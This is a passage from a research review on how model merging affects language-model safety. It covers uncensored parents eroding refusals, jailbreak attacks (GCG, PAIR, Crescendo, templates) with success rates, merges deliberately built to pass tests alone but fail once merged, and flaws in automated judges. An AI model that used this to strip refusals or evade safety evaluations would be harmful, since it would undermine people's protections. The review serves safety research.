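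The test also favours the remedy in two ways. Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals used for tuning and scored the final test, so any blind spot it has affects both. The tuning questions also cover the same 14 harm categories as BeaverTails. The scores show that the remedy works for the kinds of request covered in tuning, but users might make other kinds.

Finally, the remedy takes more computing power than a hobbyist's laptop can provide, whereas ordinary merging is popular because it takes so little. Each search took about 45 minutes on four A100 data-centre graphics processors, and it would have to be repeated for every new combination of parents.

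### Does one bad parent spoil the merge?

The Llama pair is the best evidence against the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch." Its unsafe parent was the least safe in the experiment, yet every merge of the pair scored at least 79.8 for alignment. The Mistral merges lost more alignment even though their unsafe parent was safer than Llama's. At least across these three combinations, a parent's alignment score is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will harm a merge. Hammoud and colleagues recommend testing all the parents before merging, but their results suggest testing the finished merge too.

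The subtitle is also broader than the experiment. MAmmoTH, WizardMath and OpenBioLLM are specialist models with weak refusals, not uncensored models. Later work, including that of Ma and colleagues, measured merges with deliberately uncensored parents at increasing coefficients. Such parents plausibly do more damage, but the 2024 data can't settle whether they do, because OpenBioLLM was already quite unsafe and did the least damage.

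A parent can also be unsafe in a way that testing it with harmful requests won't reveal. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful data can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) examines whether that behaviour persists when merging dilutes the weights that produce it, and notes that merging has received much less attention here than steering a model's internal activations. BeaverTails only measures whether a model answers harmful questions safely, so a merge could score well on it and still have this problem.

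The experiment was also a static test, so a score of 96.0 is weak evidence of how the merge would hold up under an adaptive attack.

More basically, the remedy requires at least one safe parent, as Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge. If no model in the pool refuses a question, there is no refusal to learn from and the question can't be used. The parents also need to share an architecture and a chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking in a conversation.

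Merges of separate specialists also lack the safety floor that *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* describes for merges of a base model with its own instruction-tuned version. The three-parent merge and the public seven-parent merge were each clearly less safe than its least safe parent.

### Later tests: one safe parent among several

Later studies more often changed this design than repeated it. Most start with a model specialized for safety and measure how much of its refusal behavior remains after merging it with other models.

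When two models are merged, the safety of the result depends on the coefficient, which sets each parent's share, as one would expect. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) uses the multilingual model Aya 23 and averages a model fine-tuned only on safety data with a general-purpose one. As the safety model's share rose, the merge became much safer, but its general performance fell. A share of 0.3 was enough to outperform a single model trained on a mixture with 15% safety data. This is encouraging for anyone who controls the coefficients, since a fairly small share of a strongly safe parent had a large effect.

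*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with five specialists for each of eight base models. The bases are the raw and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. One specialist in each set was trained on about 350,000 safety examples, and the others on instruction following, maths, coding and languages other than English. Three of the four safety tests count refusals of harmful prompts. The fourth, XSTest, also checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

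He and colleagues report only an average over the five skills, including safety, so their results don't show how much safety each merge kept. Each skill's score is the merge's result divided by the matching specialist's. A merge that matched the specialists on four skills but lost half of its refusals would still score 90%. The eight merging methods average between 83% and 90%, and merges of instruction-tuned models do much better than merges of raw ones. With Llama-3.2-3B, for example, TIES scores 63% on the raw version and 98.6% on the instruction-tuned version.

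Tung, Kim and colleagues (2026) filled that gap in *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging*. They merged three of the MergeBench sets with seven methods, including plain averaging, TIES and DARE, and published the safety scores separately. The ranges below cover all seven methods, and higher scores are safer.

| Base model | Safety training in the base? | Average of four safety tests | HarmBench score |
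|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No, raw pretrained | 40–45% | 36–44% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Yes | 62–74% | 61–81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 74–85% | 75–81% |

The raw base did worst by a wide margin. In that merge, refusal comes almost entirely from the safety specialist, and plain averaging of five parents scales the specialist's task vector down to a fifth. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because the smallest model in the table, Gemma, did much better than the raw Llama. The three sets differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the idea that a merge keeps refusing more easily when its base already refuses.

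Across all 21 merges, safety fell an average of 16.8 points short of the best specialist, even though one of the five merged specialists had trained only on safety. Only instruction following had a larger shortfall, at 23 points. Maths and coding each fell short by a little over 9 points.

Tung and colleagues then tried a repair that, like the 2024 remedy, treats safety as a skill to measure and protect. Their method, SigMerge, tests the merge on 100 examples of each skill and compares it with the best specialist. It then adds back some of each specialist's largest weight changes, adding back more for the skills that fell furthest behind. SigMerge recovered an average of 56% of the lost safety and raised HarmBench scores in all 21 merges.

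The repair made six of the seven merges built on the raw Llama-3.2-3B worse at resisting "Do Anything Now" prompts, which people write to get a chatbot to ignore its rules. Those six resisted only about 23% to 29% of these prompts, even though their average safety score had gone up.

The choice of merging method can matter as much as the choice of base. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) compares merges of specialists that trained for different lengths of time, using models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. Merges made by plain averaging never refused more than 25% of HarmBench requests. TIES merges refused far more, reaching 68.5% for the largest model when the specialists had trained for three times the reference length. This is probably because safety training makes fairly concentrated changes to the weights, which TIES preserves by keeping only the largest changes, while averaging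 dilutes all changes. In the earlier worked example, the same trimming kept an uncensored parent's changes at full strength. TIES seems to favour the parent with the largest changes, which in this experiment was often the safety specialist.

The same paper tested a method that chooses parents by accuracy on validation questions. At best, its merges refused 9%, 12.5% and 23% of HarmBench requests for the three model sizes, no better than plain averaging. This is probably because the method can drop the safety specialist whenever including it lowers accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues' search had a similar flaw two years earlier. It scored merges only on accuracy, so it chose coefficients that reduced refusals.

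## Is a merge safe when all its parents are safe?

A merge of safe parents is usually safe, if "safe" means refusing harmful requests that are stated directly. Merges of ordinary fine-tunes of a safety-trained assistant keep almost all of that assistant's refusals. The evidence is weaker for other safety skills, such as judging how harmful a request is, and for merges that mix a safety-trained model with its own base model.

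### Ordinary fine-tunes of one assistant

The broadest test, in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026), covers 60 merges. The researchers started from six safety-trained chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each one separately on five ordinary datasets: two of general instructions, two of coding and one of school maths. They then merged every pair of versions of the same chat model, ten per chat model, and sent the merges undisguised harmful requests from the public AdvBench list.

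The average attack success rate was between 0.0 and 0.04, depending on the chat model. The paper gives no unit. If these are fractions, the worst family answered 4% of the requests harmfully. However, the main results table lists 0.0% for all six families, so the true rates may be lower. The parents also scored close to zero, so merging changed very little.

This was an easy test to pass. The researchers trained each parent for only one pass through its dataset, and the chat models refused nearly all of these requests to begin with. The chat model was also the base of each merge, which helps preserve refusals. Ma and colleagues ran a harder test by building their maths merges on bases that differ in how firmly they refuse.

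In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a control on a raw pretrained base, so refusal had to come from the parents. Each pair combined a safety-trained chat model with another instruction-tuned model from the same family. The table shows the share of 520 AdvBench requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Family | Chat model | Second parent | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
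| Llama 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 25.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% |

The Llama 3 merge did worse than both parents, but only by about six answers compared with the second parent. The Llama 2 merge did better than both of its parents. The good results are probably because both task vectors push the model towards refusal, so two half-strength contributions add up to roughly one full one. Merging did not improve on weak parents in the Mistral pair, where both parents and the merge each answered more than a fifth of the requests harmfully.

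Parent models with extra training in good behaviour fit the same pattern. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (not the 2024 Aya 23 study with the same title), Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained five variants each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The variants learned from examples of better and worse answers, chosen for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a mixture of these. They then merged each set of five using 13 methods.

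On the safety benchmark Salad-Bench, where a higher score is safer, the Mistral parents scored between 74.8 and 85.4, and all 13 Mistral merges scored between 80.1 and 84.4. Ten of the 13 Llama merges stayed within their parents' range of 89.8 to 92.4. The other three scored below every parent, and the lowest scored 88.0.

Two of those three merges had also become much more likely to answer harmless questions. OR-Bench tests whether a model wrongly refuses questions that only look harmful, and a higher score means fewer wrong refusals. The original Llama model scored 27 and the best parent 59, while these two merges scored 68 and 70. A general shift towards answering probably also made them lose a few correct refusals. The third merge, made with plain TIES, lost about as much safety as one of the others but scored only 29 on OR-Bench, 2 points above the original model.

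*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why refusals survive. The researchers added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four safety-trained chat models and counted refusals at each step. Refusals stayed at their original level until the changes reached a certain size, then collapsed abruptly. The researchers call the region where refusals hold steady a safety basin, and found that a fine-tuned model that stays inside it keeps its refusals.

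Whether a merge stays inside depends partly on its coefficients. Suppose k parents have task vectors of the same length d, all at right angles to each other, as the task vectors of separate fine-tunes nearly are. If every parent has the same coefficient λ, then

> distance of the merge from the base = λ × √k × d

Averaging two parents (λ = 0.5) puts the merge 0.71d from the safe base, closer than either parent. Adding both at full strength (λ = 1) puts it at 1.41d, and adding five puts it at 2.24d. So averaging harmless fine-tunes of a safe model is unlikely to move the merge out of the basin, but adding many of them at full strength might.

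Peng and colleagues measured the basin in random directions, but training doesn't move weights at random. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples broke the refusals of Llama 2's chat model. A merge can be close to a safe model and still be unsafe if its weights differ from that model's in a harmful direction.

### A merge that refuses but can no longer grade harm

Refusing is only one safety skill. A company that runs a medical chatbot may also want a model that rates how dangerous each question is, so that staff can review the worst ones. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a merge can keep both skills.

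Researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, in two separate runs. One run used about 9,000 examples from CARES, a set of medical prompts, and taught the model to sort prompts into four levels of harm. The other used 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak and taught it to refuse harmful requests, even disguised ones. The researchers then merged the two fine-tuned models in equal parts.

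| Model | Harm level graded correctly | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

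The four merges kept most of the refusals of harmful requests but became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original Gemma. Testing only harmful requests would miss this problem.

Guessing among four equally common levels would give 25% accuracy, so scores of 12.9% and below suggest that the merges often gave no grade at all. The accuracy figure counts missing grades as wrong, so the merges may have kept some ability to recognise harm that their answers didn't show.

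The grading fine-tune also shows that "safe parent" is a loose term. It refused only 0.8% of the disguised requests, so it is the least safe model in the table by refusal rate. But it had learned to reply with a harm level, such as "level 3", which neither refuses a dangerous request nor helps with it.

#### Why refusal won

Choudhary and colleagues propose that the cause is a difference in size between the two task vectors. Layer by layer, the refusal task vector is four to five times as long as the grading one, probably because the refusal model had about 29 times as many training examples. They ruled out the possibility that the two fine-tunes changed the weights in opposite directions, because the cosine between the task vectors was 0.011, which means they are almost at right angles.

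If the task vector of a refusal fine-tune is 4.5 times as long as another and at right angles to it, their sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the refusal vector and 0.22 with the other. The merge therefore moves in almost the same direction as the refusal fine-tune. Work on other skills has found similar problems. *DisTaC* (2025) reports that a single oversized task vector made every merging method tested perform worse, by up to 14%. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) found a roughly 30-fold difference in size between the task vector from training on example answers and the one from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The larger vector dominated the merge, and TIES and DARE did poorly.

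The size of the parents' weight changes explains the TIES result better than the linear one. When two parents change a weight in opposite directions, TIES favours the parent with the larger change, and it kept the refusal fine-tune's direction in 73.5% of these cases. Linear averaging keeps half of the grading task vector, however long the other vector is. That may be too little for grading to work. Merging the grading fine-tune with the original Gemma at λ = 0.5 would test this, but the researchers don't report such a merge.

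The SLERP result adds little because the weights were close enough for SLERP to match plain averaging. The cosine similarity between the fine-tuned and original Gemma weights was above 0.99987 in every layer, which means fine-tuning rotated each layer's weights by less than one degree. Yet one fine-tune raised refusals from 29% to 88%, and the other cut them to almost nothing. The direction of a change matters at least as much as its size, as with the safety basin.

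Merging doesn't always preserve refusals, either. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, plain averaging diluted the safety specialist. With DARE-TIES in the same experiment, merges at the two larger model sizes kept the most refusals when the specialists had trained for five times the reference length. Longer training usually changes the weights more, so this is consistent with the size of those changes playing a part.

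#### What the rerun confirms

To test whether the amount of training data explained the result, Choudhary and colleagues trained the refusal model again on only 9,000 examples, the same number used to train the grading model, and repeated the merges. The share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell about 40-fold.

Grading did not recover in three of the four merges. It scored 10.5% with linear averaging and SLERP and 0.4% with TIES, slightly lower than before. This is good evidence that the unequal datasets were not the only cause.

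Only the DARE-TIES merge changed in the way the size explanation predicts. Its grading accuracy rose from 0.8% to 20%, while its refusals fell from 85% to 29%. It was still poor at both tasks, since 20% is below chance and the original Gemma refused 29% of the same requests without any extra training.

Choudhary and colleagues treat the rerun as causal evidence that size matters, which seems too strong. If size were the main cause, a smaller gap should have helped the linear merge at least a little. The retrained model also refused less often on its own, at 77% instead of 88%, so the rerun changed two things at once, as they acknowledge. A cleaner test would rescale the two original task vectors to the same length before merging them. They leave this to future work, along with merging with unequal coefficients. Their results come from one pair of fine-tunes of one small model.

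To find where in the model the damage occurs, the researchers also searched for the smallest set of attention heads that each model needs. Gemma-3-1B has 104 of these heads, which determine which earlier words the model draws on at each step. After linear merging, 43% of the heads that only the grading model needed were still in use, compared with 82% of those that only the refusal model needed. For SLERP, which produced nearly the same merge, the figures were 67% and 71%. Such a large difference between two near-identical models suggests that the search is too noisy to support firm conclusions.

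### Merging back towards the raw base

Some people merge a safety-trained model with the raw model it came from. This can reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning tends to cause, and it can also improve accuracy. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, a mix of 40% instruction-tuned and 60% raw Gemma-3-12B scored 44.3% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects. The instruction-tuned model scored 39.8% and the raw model 42.4%.

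Adding even a small share of the raw model makes the merge less safe. In the table, a higher ToxiGen score means a safer model, and a higher WMDP score means more hazardous knowledge.

| Share of instruction-tuned model | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
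| 10% | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0% (raw model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Mixing in 10% of the raw model lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points and Qwen's by 25. WMDP scores stayed flat, probably because both models in each pair share the pretraining that gave them most of their knowledge. A user who picked the Gemma mix with the best exam score would get a model that does about as badly on ToxiGen as the raw one.

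The ToxiGen scores may not measure how much toxic text a model writes, although the researchers describe the test that way. The raw Gemma and the three merges closest to it all scored exactly 43.2, which would be a strange coincidence if each were writing its own text. The evaluation software they used normally runs ToxiGen as a yes-or-no question about whether a statement is hateful, and models that all gave the same answer to every question would get identical scores. If the test was run that way, the merges got worse at recognising hateful statements, which resembles the loss of harm grading in the Gemma-3-1B merges.

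#### Is the raw model a safety floor?

The paper's "safety floor" is the claim that merging a model with its raw base never makes it less safe than that base. The arithmetic of merging doesn't guarantee this, because a merge can behave less safely than any of its parents even though its weights lie between theirs. Several merges of other kinds have scored lower on safety than every parent.

The paper's own results are a mild counterexample. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the raw Qwen model on ToxiGen. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges showed more hazardous knowledge than either parent, by at most 2.4 points. These gaps are small and could be noise, since neighbouring mixes are so similar that they hardly count as separate tests. But they mean the floor is at best approximate.

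The raw model is already public, but some of the merges are much more useful. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the raw Gemma scored 19.4% and the instruction-tuned one 77.1%. The merge with 10% raw weights scored 76.2%, so it kept almost all of the instruction-tuned model's ability to do as a user asks, even though it lost most of that model's advantage on ToxiGen. The researchers advise rigorous safety testing before anyone uses such a merge.

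Refusals may hold up better than ToxiGen scores. Peng and colleagues mixed the raw Llama-2-7B with its chat version in 20 steps and sent each mix 80 AdvBench requests. With the chat model's prompt format, mixes near the chat model refused as often as the chat model did. They counted refusals crudely, by looking for stock phrases, so some of the raw model's replies counted as refusals when it was only repeating its safety instructions. The 2025 paper on Gemma and Qwen didn't test refusals, so it can't show whether those merges would also keep refusing.

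#### Stacking layers from the two models

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs*, combine the same two kinds of model without averaging weights. They take the lower layers, which are closer to the input, from the aligned model and the upper layers from its raw base. They want more varied writing, since aligned models tend to produce similar answers to the same prompt. In tests on 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, almost every merge gave answers with more varied content than the aligned model did.

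In the merging formula, the aligned model's task vector has a coefficient of 1 in the lower layers and 0 in the upper ones. This method therefore removes the effects of safety training completely from the upper layers, whereas averaging dilutes them. Sumita and colleagues warn that, as a result, their merges may not fully retain the aligned model's safety behaviour, and they advise users to test for it.

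They didn't run a safety test, so the warning is based on how the method works, not on a measured loss of safety. They built a merge for every possible split between the two models, 31 for Llama 2 and 27 for Qwen 2.5. Sending harmful requests to those merges would show how many upper layers a user can replace before the model stops refusing.

All these results concern parents that nobody had tampered with. Li and colleagues found that merging unmodified pairs produced models about as safe as their parents, but they also showed that someone can deliberately prepare models that pass safety tests on their own and fail them once merged.

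## Do refusal tests show how safe a merge is?

Refusal tests usually reveal the damage that an uncensored parent does to a merge, but they can miss a weakness that the merge inherits from its base. Most experiments on merged models, including Hammoud and colleagues' in 2024, are static tests, which send each harmful prompt once. In August 2026 Ma and colleagues published SkillSafe-Bench, which runs both a static test and several attacks on the same merges.

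They expected the two kinds of test to disagree. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and a static test checks little more than those words. If merging weakened any deeper protection, a merge could score well and still be vulnerable to an attacker. The experiments confirmed that models with good static scores can have serious weaknesses, but in most cases the base model already had the weakness.

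### The 120 merges

The main experiment covers every combination of these choices:

- **Base:** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.
- **Parent:** a maths fine-tune of the base, which the researchers trained themselves, or a public abliterated version of it.
- **Method:** task arithmetic, linear averaging, TIES or DARE-TIES.
- **Merge coefficient λ:** 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0.

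Each merge has only one parent besides the base, so the merging formula shrinks to

> merged weights = base weights + λ × (task vector of the parent)

Setting λ to 0 gives the base, and setting it to 1 gives the parent. The grid therefore runs from a safety-trained assistant to a fine-tuned version of that assistant. This isolates the effect of λ well, but it leaves out the interference between specialists that occurs when several parents are merged.

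The 400 static prompts come from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Of these, 200 are self-contained harmful requests, 100 are requests that refer to an accompanying background passage, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Under the benchmark's rules, an answer counts as harmful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. The score therefore measures a model's willingness to comply more than the danger of its answers. Ma and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if both of their judges flagged it.

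### Static results

The table gives the attack success rate for each combination of base and parent, averaged over the four methods. Lower is safer.

| Base and parent | Unmerged base | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 20% | 17% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen, uncensored | 20% | 26% | 33% | 47% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama, maths | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
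| Llama, uncensored | 17% | 19% | 24% | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral, maths | 48% | 51% | 61% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

With the uncensored parent, the rate rose at every step on all three bases, but not in proportion to λ. On Llama, it had risen by only 7 of an eventual 37 points at λ = 0.4, and the last step alone added 15. On Qwen, most of the rise came between 0.4 and 0.8. A small coefficient therefore limits the damage. According to He et al., it also preserves more of the base's general knowledge, because the merge stays closer to the base. But it makes the damage harder to detect. At λ = 0.2, the Llama merge was 2 points worse than its base, which is within sampling error.

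Damage from merging doesn't explain why the uncensored merges answered harmful requests. At λ = 0.6, the Qwen merge still scored 80% on the GSM8K maths problems, the same as its base model.

#### Other uncensored parents

The size of the rise depends on which uncensored model is merged. Ma and colleagues tested six public uncensored or abliterated versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any merging, and their static rates ranged from 21% to 68%. The models' names gave little indication of their rates. One publisher's abliterated model scored 21% in its first version and 68% in its second.

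They then merged three models from outside the main grid into Qwen with task arithmetic at λ = 0.6. The model that scored 68% on its own produced a merge at 62%, and a model uncensored by further training, which scored 63%, produced a merge at 47%. The merge with the 21% model was no less safe than the base. A parent's own score is thus a fair guide to whether it will make a merge less safe but a rough guide to how much, since two parents only 5 points apart gave merges 15 points apart at the same λ.

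#### The maths merges and the copyright prompts

The maths merges on Qwen and Llama looked safer than their bases, even though maths training doesn't teach a model to refuse. Ma and colleagues traced the improvement largely to the copyright prompts. HarmBench scores these prompts with a hash check, which flags an answer only if it reproduces the protected text. Ma and colleagues instead used their two judges, which can flag an answer that merely looks like an attempt. The judges flagged 21% of the copyright answers from the bases and maths merges, but the hash check flagged none when they rescored the same answers.

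The grid still uses the two judges' scores for the copyright prompts, so the unmerged bases' rates of 17% to 20% are probably too high as well. The maths results on these two bases are better read as "no damage found" than as an improvement.

Maths may also be an unusually harmless skill to add. Ma and colleagues merged two other benign fine-tunes into Qwen. A coding one gave a static rate of 24%, close to the base's 20%. One trained on the broad instructions of the Alpaca dataset, which wasn't designed to weaken refusals, gave 28%. That is about 32 more harmful answers out of 400 than the base gave, which is more than chance would easily explain.

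#### Why Mistral behaved differently

On Mistral, the maths parent damaged safety as much as the uncensored parent did, and slightly more at the middle coefficients. Ma and colleagues suggest that Mistral's safety training was already weak, so any change to the weights weakens it further. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one base model with weak safety training.

The two Mistral parents may also look similar because the test has a ceiling. Even the least safe uncensored Qwen model gave harmful answers to only 68% of the prompts, and the Mistral merges were already at 64% to 66%. That left little room for a static test to show a difference between a harmless parent and a dangerous one.

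The Mistral result also qualifies the reassuring evidence on merges of safe parents. Ordinary fine-tunes kept their refusals when the original assistant refused nearly everything. Mistral refused less to begin with, and a maths fine-tune raised its rate by 17 points.

### Why the merging method hardly mattered

With the same base, parent and λ, the four methods' rates never differed by more than 3.5 points, or 14 answers out of 400. Changing the parent or the base could move the rate by 50 points or more.

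The arithmetic of a one-parent merge explains much of this. Linear averaging, in its usual form, takes (1 − λ) of the base and λ of the parent. Since the parent is the base plus its task vector, this gives

> (1 − λ) × base + λ × (base + task vector) = base + λ × task vector

This is task arithmetic, so two of the four methods should have produced the same model. Their scores still differed by up to 2.6 points, which is a rough measure of the experiment's noise. Most of the differences between the other methods are about that size.

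TIES loses its main purpose when there is only one parent, because its vote on the direction of each change settles disagreements between parents. It then only trims small changes. DARE's rescaling keeps the expected total change the same.

The merging method sometimes matters. With five specialists per merge, the methods He and colleagues tested differed by almost 7 points in the average skill they retained. In another experiment with several specialists, models merged with TIES refused far more harmful requests than models merged by plain averaging.

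The importance of the base model fits wider evidence. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Success rates were similar within a model family but very different between families. They showed no link to model size between 7 and 70 billion weights. The developer's training of the base seems to matter much more than its size.

### Results under attack

Ma and colleagues attacked some of the merges using 50 of the 400 prompts, chosen at random. They used GCG, which searches for an attack using gradients, PAIR, which has another model rewrite the prompt, and Crescendo, which builds up to the request over a conversation. They also placed the requests in templates based on well-known jailbreaks, and scored the least refusing of six answers.

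Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe on the static test, but they behaved very differently under attack. On the same 50 prompts, GCG raised the share that the unmerged Qwen answered from 24% to 48%, and the share that its maths merges answered from 10–24% to 28–38%. The unmerged Llama rose only from 20% to 22%, and its maths merges stayed at 12% or below. Extending the search from 100 to 500 steps left a Llama maths merge at 12%. The attack did not raise the share for Mistral, which was already answering half of the prompts.

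Templates were more effective than GCG on both models. They succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests to the Qwen maths merges and 22% to 24% of requests to the Llama ones. PAIR, run with a small attacking model, succeeded on 16% of requests for Qwen and 8% for Llama.

To check whether having six attempts gave the template attack an unfair advantage, Ma and colleagues scored each template separately on one Qwen maths merge. One template alone reached 74%, slightly above the 70% reached by choosing the least refusing of the six answers, because the judges sometimes rated the chosen answer safe. Four of the six templates reached only 6% to 14%, so someone who tried just one of those would have thought the merge was fairly safe.

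The ranking of models can also depend on the attack. On a Gemma-2-9B maths merge, GCG succeeded on 4% of requests and templates on 60%. On a Phi-4-mini merge, GCG succeeded on 32% and templates on 14%. Ma and colleagues call Phi-4-mini robust and Gemma fragile based on the template results, but an attacker who downloads a merge has its weights and could use either method.

### Inherited or added?

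Showing that merging caused a weakness requires running the same attack on the merge and on its unmerged base. Ma and colleagues ran GCG on all six bases they tested and published template results for four of them, which the table shows. The merges in the table use task arithmetic or its equivalent at λ = 0.6. The static rates cover 400 prompts and the template rates 50.

| Base model | Test | Unmerged base | Maths merge | Uncensored merge |
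|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Static | 20% | 10% | 46% |
| | Templates | 76% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Static | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| | Templates | 54% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Static | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| | Templates | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Phi-4-mini | Static | 12% | 14% | 42% |
| | Templates | 16% | 14% | 72% |

Gemma was vulnerable to templated prompts before merging. The unmerged model answered 64% of them harmfully, and its maths merge answered 60%. The static test missed this weakness in both models, and the merge answered only 2% of the static prompts harmfully. The smaller Qwen shows the same pattern, with harmful answers to 76% of templated prompts before merging and 70% after.

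In Phi-4-mini, by contrast, merging did add the weakness. The base and its maths merge both withstood most templated requests, but adding the uncensored parent raised the share that succeeded from 16% (8 of 50) to 72% (36 of 50), an increase much too large to be chance.

The result for Qwen2.5-14B is less clear. Its maths merge was 16 points weaker than the base under templates, a difference of eight prompts. Merging may have done some harm, but with samples this small the gap could also be due to chance.

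Ma and colleagues published no template result for the unmerged Llama base, so the 22% to 24% for the Llama maths merges has no baseline. In their GCG results, the base was at 22%, the maths merges at 6% to 12%, and the uncensored merges at 30% to 34%.

These comparisons narrow the paper's main claim that static safety doesn't predict robustness to attack. The claim holds between base models, since Gemma had the best static score of the six and one of the worst template scores. Static tests did better within a family of merges from one base. The uncensored parent raised the static rate by 12 to 30 points on every base in the table, including Phi-4-mini, where the danger was new. Running the static test on both the base and the merge would have given a warning each time.

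The static change doesn't show how weak the base model already was, and it is a poor guide to how much weakness was added. It was 26 points on Qwen2.5-7B, where the template rate didn't rise at all, and 30 points on Phi-4-mini, where the template rate rose by 56 points. Part of the reason is that the Qwen2.5-7B base already failed on three quarters of templated requests, so its rate had little room to rise.

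Ma and colleagues also ran Crescendo on Qwen, where it succeeded on 20% of prompts for the base and 14% for its uncensored merge. This agrees with the template result, but the attack was weak because the attacking model was small. GCG, however, had a 62% success rate on the Qwen merge made with the model uncensored by further training, against 48% on the base. An uncensored parent may therefore still add some weakness to a fragile base. The same paper proposes a way to screen parents and repair merges from their weights, but the repair can't make a merge more robust than the base it started from.

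### How solid are the numbers?

With 50 prompts, one answer changes the rate by 2 percentage points. The difference between Qwen and Llama under templates and the rise on Phi-4-mini are both far larger than the sampling error, but most differences between neighbouring values of λ are not. For Qwen's maths merges, the researchers pooled three values of λ and estimated that GCG raised the rate by 17 points over the static test, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 25. Without the copyright prompts, the estimate was 25 points. They didn't adjust for making 21 such comparisons.

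They also departed from a rule they had set in advance, which was to present a general gap between static and attack results as a headline finding only if it averaged more than 15 points, with a confidence interval that excluded 10. The gap was large on some bases and absent on others, and it averages about 5 points across all 21 models in the GCG table. Their 20-point average for Qwen covers the base and its maths merges, and including the uncensored merges lowers it to 12.

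Ma and colleagues disclose the change and report the difference between bases instead. Their reading of the data is reasonable, but they chose it after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than a confirmed prediction. They also chose the template attack to sort fragile bases from robust ones after GCG had produced a different ranking. Testing new bases with both attacks would show whether the pattern holds.

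#### Errors by the judges

Automated judges make mistakes that could affect some of these figures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of judging the same answers, including both judges in SkillSafe-Bench. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 answers from GCG attacks by hand and found 48 successes. HarmBench's classifier missed 21 of them, mostly on requests for misinformation, and Llama Guard 3 wrongly counted 20 other answers as successes. A rule that requires both judges to agree would have missed at least 21 of the 48, so Ma and colleagues' rates may be too low for some kinds of request.

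*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that automated judges can also make the opposite error, labelling harmless answers as harmful. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people agreed with the flag in only 1,437 cases. On a balanced subset, four other judges, including both of those used by Ma and colleagues, were right only slightly more often than chance. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so requiring two judges to agree doesn't guarantee a correct label.

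That sample is hard because it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Ma and colleagues checked 100 answers from both static and attack tests, and their rule matched human labels 84% of the time. Judge errors could easily shift a rate by several points, but they could explain the gap between Llama's 22% and Qwen's 70% only if they were extreme and differed sharply between models. Scoring with HarmBench's classifier alone still gave roughly a threefold difference.

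#### One answer per prompt

A static test can also understate the risk from users who make no attempt to attack the model. Open-weight models normally choose their words with some randomness, so asking again can produce a different answer. If each attempt has an independent probability p of a harmful answer, the probability of at least one in K attempts is

> 1 − (1 − p)^K

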